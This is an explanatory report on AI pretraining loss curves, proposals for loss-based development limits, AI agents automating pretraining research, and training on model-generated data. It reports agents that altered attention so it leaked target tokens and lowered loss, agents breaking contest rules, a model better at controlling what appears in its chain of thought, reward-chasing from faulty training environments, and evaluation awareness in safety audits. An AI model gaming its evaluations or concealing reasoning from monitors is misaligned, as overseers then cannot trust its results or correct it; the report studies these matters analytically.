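OpenAI scored every model on the same text, a fixed snapshot of company code held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. After more than a year of posing open mathematics problems to its models, OpenAI moved to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce what Pachocki calls "groundbreaking results". An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures.

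The table below converts these values, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is the geometric mean, over the text, of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
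| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

GPT-4's loss is equivalent to choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens, while the newer models are close to a coin flip. This improvement took three years of work, and it compounds over a text. Across 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct sequence about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does (*e* raised to the power of 100 × 0.15). Loss also varies a lot between tokens. Many tokens in a program are nearly certain, such as a closing bracket or a variable name from the line above, so much of the loss comes from the places where the programmer had a real choice.

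Pachocki calls pretraining "training a compressor", because a good predictor can also be used to compress files. Compression software can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave it probability *p*, so likely tokens take little space. By this measure, GPT-4 would need about 1.3 bits per token for OpenAI's code, and the mathematics model about 1.1.

Most of the improvement in loss came in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published points. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier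 pace, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Using public information, the forum commenter gw (2026) reaches a similar view in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problems, it applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had plenty of spare computation. This seems the best default explanation. But loss falls both when the recipe improves and when the training run gets bigger, so outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing how much computation each run used.

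### Anthropic's curve and the capability scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss curve for Claude models on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's report on his charts, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for the best internal model in November.

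*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's much lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models predict better. Both curves steepen in 2026, but Anthropic's steepens much less. Its loss fell by 0.029 in the fourteen months to April 2026 and by another 0.025 in the next seven, or about 1.7 times as fast. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the last point is an unreleased model and the earlier ones had already been released. Anthropic's curve also has no plateau as long as OpenAI's. This fits gw's account that much of OpenAI's sudden improvement came from catching up on delayed work.

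Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心 gives these pairs:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own data | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
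| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so a small AECI gap between the two companies' models is weak evidence of a difference in capability.

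The first three rows matter most for Kaplan's argument. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. That is more than the 16.4 points between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's internal model of November. The three Sonnet models show a smaller gain of 10.5 points, also with no change in loss to three decimal places.

The losses are equal partly because OpenAI measures the base model before post-training, so ten models post-trained from one base would all have the same loss. The large differences in AECI show how much can change afterwards. OpenAI used heavy reinforcement learning to turn o1 and o3 into reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models also use more computation on each answer, so the 22 points include the benefits of both training and thinking for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities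 Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a lower loss alone did not make it the stronger model. However, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which it beat by 10 points. Better pretraining therefore seems to have helped, though less than the reinforcement learning that went into o1 and o3. The figures don't include the score that GPT-4.5's base model would have reached with o3's post-training.

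Among Anthropic's recent models, a model with slightly lower loss can also score worse. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. It scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2, though their losses were within 0.001 of each other.

### Does post-training add ability or draw it out?

Pachocki accepts the main fact behind these pairs. He lists as one weakness of his own measure that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. But in his account, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out and direct what the base model could already do in some form.

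His evidence is that new abilities appeared as loss fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and that discovery led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason. Reinforcement learning would have had much less to strengthen if GPT-4 had not already been able to reason in writing. The recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came after loss fell below 0.8.

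It is hard to decide what counts as a latent ability. GPT-4's base model had nearly the same loss as o3's. If everything that reinforcement learning can eventually produce was latent in the base model, then something very like o3's skill at mathematics was already present in 2023, and it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the claim. A more useful version would be that the same post-training produces a stronger model from a base with a lower loss. Researchers could test this by giving several bases identical post-training. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come fairly close to such a test, because Anthropic post-trained them in the same batch, and the one with the lower loss scored two points higher. That agrees with Pachocki, but it is a single pair with a small gap.

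The mathematics results don't clearly show that lower loss caused the improvement, because OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same years. thezvi objects that when everything improves over time, a correlation between loss and mathematical skill is little evidence of cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which ability would arrive at which loss, and Pachocki makes the same point. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A falling loss may therefore be a sign that new abilities are coming, but developers can't use it to work out which ones to test for.

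机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss began to fall roughly 4 to 10 times as fast in 2026, while its capability scores on the ECI did not accelerate to the same degree. This suggests that a given reduction in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. On the evidence so far, pretraining and post-training both contribute to capability, and their shares change from year to year. OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with hardly any reduction in loss, but pretraining has been contributing again since then.

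### How far to trust the numbers

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 910. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.91 per token. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might cut it into 950 tokens, and the loss would be 0.96 per token, although the model predicts the file just as well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If they don't, the chart probably understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and part of the long plateau is due to the new tokenizer. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

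Microsoft made a direct comparison by scoring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggests bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the size of the file in bytes. The file size doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The companies would still need to agree on a test text, and OpenAI is unlikely to give every competitor a copy of its code.

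The choice of text also affects results within a single company. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would do badly on code because of their training data, and that this would be a poor guide to their general ability. The same effect could make newer models look better than they are. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, the loss on its codebase could fall faster than the models improved at anything else. OpenAI could largely settle whether this happened by publishing its models' losses on several kinds of text.

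The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI scaling, worries that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. With a small set, a few unusual files can shift the average, and a model that happens to have seen similar code has an advantage. But every model is tested on the same files, so random variation is a poor explanation for a steady fall across several models. It is a better reason to ignore a small gap, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3.

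The floor, or irreducible loss, for OpenAI's code is also unknown. If the loss above the floor shrinks with computation at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula, then with a floor of 0.3, moving from 0.91 to 0.76 would require about 5 times as much effective computation (computation multiplied by any gains in efficiency). With a floor of 0.6, it would require about 40 times as much. The same published numbers could therefore represent a modest advance or a very large one. Pachocki expects progress on the chart to slow as models approach the floor and each small reduction in loss to represent a larger gain in intelligence, which a straight line through the points, such as METR's, can't capture.

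### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit to staying within each one until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects monitoring to progress too slowly for developers to use the full speed-up in pretraining that AI may soon make possible. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

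A limit at the top of Pachocki's window would probably have to come into force within months to have any effect. OpenAI's internal model was already at 0.732 in November. At METR's recent slope of 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. This extrapolates from less than a year of data.

Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts and forecast it, with some error, before the run starts. A limit could therefore stop a project before the company has a finished model that it wants to use. Loss will also probably still differ between models that have all passed a given benchmark.

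Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His first objection to using loss as a limit is based on the pairs above. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

He also expects developers to make their loss look worse than it is once a limit depends on it. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this that need not weaken the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, when much of the final reduction in loss usually happens. It could add other training objectives, or use text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining a noisy draft and doesn't train on the usual loss. It could also leave the test text in a format that the model has rarely seen. In the summary of Kaplan's point in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*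 (2026), none of this requires an intention to cheat, and a developer would give up almost nothing by doing it, whereas one that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Outside evaluators with access to the training code could catch some of these tricks, but they would have to judge whether each unusual choice had a legitimate purpose.

The most important safety objection to limiting pretraining is that it would encourage developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can make a model habitually chase scores, and Anthropic says that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites automated audits of four models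 that Anthropic post-trained in the same batch, in which the models with larger pretrained bases behaved better. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports misaligned behaviour scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better.

This only weakly supports the objection. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. The models compared also had bases of different sizes, whereas he worries about a small base given far more reinforcement learning than usual. To test that, Anthropic would have to vary the amount of reinforcement learning while keeping the final capability about the same.

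Stronger pretraining creates the risk that most concerns OpenAI. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when told to. He answers that developers can also build their monitoring models from stronger base models. That would help catch visible acts, such as an attempt to escape a sandbox or tamper with an evaluation, but would do less to reveal a plan the model never writes down.

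Limits on training computation, the usual alternative in law, look worse than either proposal. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and often far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in any single run, though the developer would still need enormous computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Nearly two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws assumed capability would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, but a lower threshold would have the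 same weakness as methods improve.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that research people still oversee. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. Kaplan supports a suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

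Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two proposals overlap a good deal. They differ in when a developer would have to stop. Pachocki's limit could prevent a company from training a model at all, while most of Kaplan's checks would apply to a model the company had already trained and had strong commercial reasons to use.

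## AI agents doing pretraining research

An AI agent can try hundreds of changes to pretraining without a person judging each result, because the loss provides an automatic score for each experiment. Agents have done this in public since early 2026. They reliably improve small models, and the best one has come fairly close to the human record in a well-known contest. But they mostly combine methods that people had already published, and the public experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

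### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets a coding agent run overnight experiments on training a small language model. The model trains on one chip, using a simplified version of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source code for building a small chatbot. The human researcher writes instructions for the agent in a text file instead of editing the Python code (Karpathy, 2026).

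The agent edits the training script, for example by changing the learning rate or adding a layer. The script then trains a model for five minutes. If the validation loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous script. In outline:

```
best_script = the starting script
best_loss   = train(best_script, 5 minutes)
log         = empty

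repeat until someone stops the program:
    new_script = agent_edit(best_script, instructions, log)
    new_loss   = train(new_script, 5 minutes)
    if new_loss < best_loss:
        best_script = new_script
        best_loss   = new_loss
    add the edit and new_loss to log
```

The time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each token, but it processes fewer tokens in five minutes, so it has to learn enough more per token to make up the difference. The limit also favours changes that help early in training.

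Karpathy said he left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). Seven hundred five-minute runs would take 58 hours one after another, so he must have run some at the same time or cut some short. These experiments used a 12-layer model. He then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model, which trained 11% faster. The time eight H100 chips needed to train a model that matched the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. The gain surprised Karpathy, who thought he had already tuned the code fairly well by hand.

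Six days before the agent's record, the time had fallen 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Most of that drop came from switching to ClimbMix, an Nvidia training dataset that another contributor had found to work well. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The public version of autoresearch lets the agent edit only the training script, so an agent using it could not have made this switch.

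One commenter on Hacker News dismissed the approach as reinvented hyperparameter tuning, an automatic search over settings such as the learning rate. Karpathy disagreed because the agent learns from each experiment before trying the next and can change any part of the code. But he conceded that without more specific instructions, it seems to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". A good way to settle the argument would be to give an ordinary tuning program the same 700 runs and compare the results.

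### Training the agent on its results

The language model that proposes the edits in autoresearch never changes. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe a version in which it does. Their agent reads the current script and its 32 most recent experiments, then proposes an edit. Its reward is the amount by which the new loss beats the previous best, with a penalty for code that fails to run. After each experiment, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO updates the agent's weights. In the outline above, this would add one line at the end of the loop:

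```
    update the agent's weights, with reward = previous best_loss - new_loss
```

A separate program fits a curve to the loss every 30 seconds and stops unpromising runs. Jain and colleagues report that after one night and 101 experiments, their agent reached a loss of 2.681 bits per byte. An agent without the extra training reached 2.734, random search 2.791, and the human-written starting script 2.847. After a week, they say, their agent had reached 2.608.

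There are good reasons to disregard these results. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic has never released that model's weights. Their untrained agent was GPT-4o, so even if the numbers were right, the difference between the two base models could explain the gap between the agents. The losses are also implausibly high. Record nanochat runs end at about 0.72 to 0.75 bits per byte. A five-minute run would do worse, but 2.7 is roughly what ordinary file-compression software achieves on English text.

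The paper also has mistakes in its details. The abstract reports about 300 experiments in a night, three times the number in the results. With the values supplied, the formula for the benefit of stopping bad runs early gives 1.52 times as many experiments per hour, but the paper reports 1.35. A bonus meant to encourage novel edits is largest for an exact copy of an earlier edit. The author list includes "Claude AI", with DeepMind as its employer. The proof that the method converges doesn't help show that it works, because the proof assumes that the agent always has some minimum chance of proposing an improvement.

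Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much more credible experiment at Stanford, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-30B, a model with public weights. In each round, Qwen3-30B proposed 128 changes to a small model's training script, and an automated system coded and ran them all. The average score rose over 68 rounds, but the best score did not. The proposals increasingly became versions of two simple changes, one to how the network normalises its internal values and the other to average the weights from several points in training. These versions made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

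The reward explains this collapse. A simple change usually runs and helps a little, while an ambitious one often crashes and scores zero, so the training favoured simple changes. That works well for a model answering school mathematics questions, where the developers want every answer to be right, but a research team would accept 127 failures for one breakthrough. Si and colleagues tried rewarding variety and longer reasoning, saw no clear early gains, and left the problem open.

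### Faster training code

Si and colleagues had more success with a search that did not change the models' weights. They modelled it on AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for later rounds. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chip) 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Judging by these figures, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time.

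A saving of 1% is small, but it applied to the training of a frontier model. A faster kernel does the same calculation as the old one, so engineers can trust the improvement after checking the kernel's output and timing it, without guessing whether a larger model would learn as well.

With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

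Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Running 52 times as fast means cutting running time by 98%, and a company's production code is unlikely to have that much waste. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, since they all start from the same code. A model that reaches 52x does better than a person who reaches 4x in a day, but this comparison is harder to interpret because nobody has said how far the person would get in a month.

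### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, has a long record of human work with which to compare that of AI agents. METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify the 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a human partner. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but adds that recent human records look similar. Outsiders can't see how many attempts failed first, or how closely people directed the agents.

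Early agents were far behind the human contestants. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents that tried to reproduce 19 successive improvements recovered less than half of the speed-up. In the search by Si and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry at the time took 2.1. GPT-5's ideas were uneven. Its changes to the training method, as opposed to the settings, produced an average loss of 3.89, much worse than the unmodified script's 3.26, but the best one reached 3.17, lower than any change of settings achieved.

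In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect gave newer agents far more computation. Two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a track that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. The Opus 4.7 agent reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

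But the agents depended a good deal on people. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions not to, and once sat idle for two and a half hours. Both agents built on methods that human contestants were posting at the time. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, none of the agents' proposals improved on the baseline.

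For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company cut the agents off from the internet. It ran 18 models, which started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The leading human entry by then needed 2,600. These are some of the best runs:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
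| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5's large lead is partly due to its longer run. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, which is less than the 54 steps by which two runs of the same model typically differ at that point. GPT-5.5 did much worse than in May, when it reached 2,950 steps. It had only about a day this time, but it also couldn't read other contestants' entries, which probably explains part of the difference.

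None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published research, and the better models got stronger results by testing those ideas more carefully. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or a result of how the contest works. Small, safe improvements do well in a speedrun, so an agent has little reason to spend days on an idea that will probably fail.

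Anthropic believes that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so it would probably say that novelty matters less than it seems. The speedrun partly supports this. METR found that shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of the 31x total speed-up, but the speedrun used a small model and a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at larger scale, two deep ideas account for most of the gain since 2012.

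### What a small test can miss

Some of what a loop like autoresearch keeps will be luck. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so the same script gives a slightly different loss each time. Suppose that none of the agent's edits has any effect. The second run then has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 700 runs the expected number of new bests is

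1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/700 ≈ 6.1,

so the loop would keep about six worthless edits. The 24-layer test shows that Karpathy's 20 changes helped as a group, but some of them may have done nothing. The loop also makes the opposite mistake. After one lucky run has set the best loss, a genuine but small improvement may fail to beat it.

Larger runs are noisy too. When Karpathy trained the same nanochat model seven times with the ClimbMix data, its average score passed the GPT-2 threshold, but three of the seven runs fell short. Because of this noise, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times. An agent that submitted 100 recipes whose true average only equalled the target would still have nearly a 10% chance of getting one accepted.

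The better agents handled noise well. In 42 runs they discovered, without being told, that a script gives slightly different results even with the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), because the chips' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two scripts on the same seed can detect smaller improvements without using more compute. Weaker agents gave up on whole families of ideas after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs.

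Repeating runs doesn't fix a faulty measurement. An agent that tests hundreds of changes on one validation text will tend to keep some that suit that text in particular, so the final recipe needs to be checked on text not used in the search. Agents can also make changes that invalidate the test. While developing their system, Si and colleagues several times found models changing the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, so that it leaked the tokens the network was supposed to predict. This lowers the loss but makes the network useless for writing text. They responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the network predict one token at a time.

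A method can also lose most of its advantage as models grow, as the earlier optimizer studies showed. A simple example from nanochat is the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update of the weights). Karpathy had chosen about half a million tokens using a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. He replaced the fixed number with a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. Contributors are now asked for changes that work across a whole series of model sizes, which an agent testing at one size can't check.

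Some speedrun ideas do work at larger scales. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer that a human contestant invented for the speedrun, later helped to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But testing an idea at frontier scale takes far more compute. One of nanochat's early record runs used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 23 million times as much. No company can do runs of that size in a loop that discards 97% of its attempts. It has to choose a few changes based on smaller tests and train with all of them at once. If the model disappoints, it may be hard to work out which change was responsible.

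### Pachocki's argument from mathematics

Less is known publicly about this work inside the companies. Karpathy has since moved to Anthropic, so later versions of his loop may be running privately. OpenAI doesn't say whether the "meaningful design contributions" it credits to AI were a new architecture or a better-chosen setting, and Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall in loss to automation.

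Pachocki expects that to change. He thinks a sudden jump could come from algorithmic research on pretraining alone, before AI takes over the whole development process, which is the point that discussions of recursive self-improvement usually concern. He points to the mathematics results at a loss of about 0.76, when answers to questions that OpenAI's staff had long thought about suddenly began to arrive one after another. Deep learning also has a history of simple insights that people missed for years. For these reasons, he thinks "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

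The history of scaling laws supports his point about missed insights. For about two years, developers followed Kaplan's rule for dividing computation between model size and data, until Chinchilla corrected it without any new mathematics. A model that could propose many such corrections and explain why they should work would be very valuable.

The lack of new ideas in the speedruns is also weaker evidence against him than it looks. The strongest OpenAI model in Prime Intellect's August test was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model had a loss of about 0.82, well above the loss at which the mathematics results began. A test of OpenAI's models on open problems a few months earlier would have wrongly suggested that they were far from producing important new mathematics.

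The analogy is much weaker for checking ideas. A mathematician can confirm a proof by reading it, but an idea about pretraining can work for a model with 100 million parameters and fail for one with 100 billion, and the only sure way to find out is to train the larger model. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiment, but he gives little weight to the cost of those experiments in his comparison.

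Suppose one in fifty of an agent's ideas would help a full-sized model, and a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Only about one in seven of the ideas that pass will be good. If the agent has ten times as many ideas, ten times as many will pass, still with about six failures for every success, and the company will have to test them on larger, more expensive models to find the good ones. To produce far more advances with the same chips, agents would have to become much better at predicting which ideas will work at scale. Prime Intellect could begin to measure this by giving its offline test to a model with a loss of 0.76, then training any new methods it finds at several sizes.

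## Models trained on data they or other models produce

AI systems can also improve a model by writing the text it learns from. In most methods, a model generates text, a verifier selects the better part of it, and either the same model or a different one trains on the selected text. Selection matters most, because a model that trains on everything it writes learns nothing new and tends to get worse.

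### Why selection adds information

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of arithmetic problem correctly 30% of the time. If it trains on all its answers, 30% of its training examples are right, so there is no reason to expect it to improve. If a checker first filters the answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers, 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones would pass. About 79% of the accepted answers would be right, and a model that learns to imitate them should be right about as often.

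The new information comes from the checker. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the selected set would still be 30% right. A checker that shared the model's mistakes could lower that figure. If it accepted half of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, accuracy would fall to about 26%. The model's answers also have to vary, because the checker can't choose between identical ones.

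Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of selection the generation-verification gap:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after selection by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

Here *f* is the model that generates answers, *g* is the verifier, and *J* is average accuracy. In the example above, the gap is 49 points. Training on the selected answers improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever it loses by imitating them imperfectly. The same model can generate answers and grade them, but this works only if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

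Improvement stops when the gap closes. Suppose the checker in the example always accepts the same wrong answers. After one round of training, the model mostly gives answers that the checker accepts, including those wrong ones. In the next round nearly everything passes, so selecting answers no longer helps, and accuracy stays at about 79%. To raise it, the developers need a checker that makes fewer mistakes, or at least different ones.

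Song and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own graded answers to school mathematics problems. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The two smaller models gained more accuracy than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to write their answers in the format the test expected.

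The gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it was under one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, presumably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't identify it either. On small sudoku puzzles, selection raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but barely changed the smaller models' accuracy, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving it.

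With the more reliable grading methods, selection removed a larger share of the remaining shortfall in models pretrained with more computation. This suggests that better base models are also better at improving themselves, which would help self-improvement compound. But Song and colleagues also found that a given verifier helped less as the generator got stronger, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator. Combining several imperfect checks helps a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model, requiring an answer to pass all three grading methods gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method.

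### Rewriting the pretraining text

In pretraining, developers can have a model rewrite web pages more clearly or turn them into questions and answers. The facts still come from the page, so the model doesn't need to have learned them already. A large model can also write new text to train a smaller one, which is a form of distillation.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method, developed at Meta, that uses a finished, post-trained model to help pretrain a new one. The software splits each document into chunks of 128 tokens and collects candidates for the next chunk: the original text, a rewrite of it by the finished model, and the new model's own attempts. A finished model scores the candidates, and the new model trains to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest. Early in training, the original text and the rewrites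 usually score highest, but the new model's own attempts do so more often as it improves.

Tan and colleagues mostly tested this by continuing to pretrain a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained separate versions for quality, factual accuracy and safety:

| Measure | Ordinary continued pretraining | Judge-guided pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations preferred to the original model's | 49.0% | 86.3% |
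| Average on standard benchmarks (quality version) | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| Factual accuracy score | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety score | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The 86.3% is probably too high. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b judged the continuations both during training and in the final test, using the same prompt, so the new model may partly have learned to produce continuations that this particular judge favors. The safety version trained with a different judge, and gpt-oss-120b still preferred its continuations 73.6% of the time. The benchmark scores, which don't depend on a judge, were four points higher than with ordinary pretraining.

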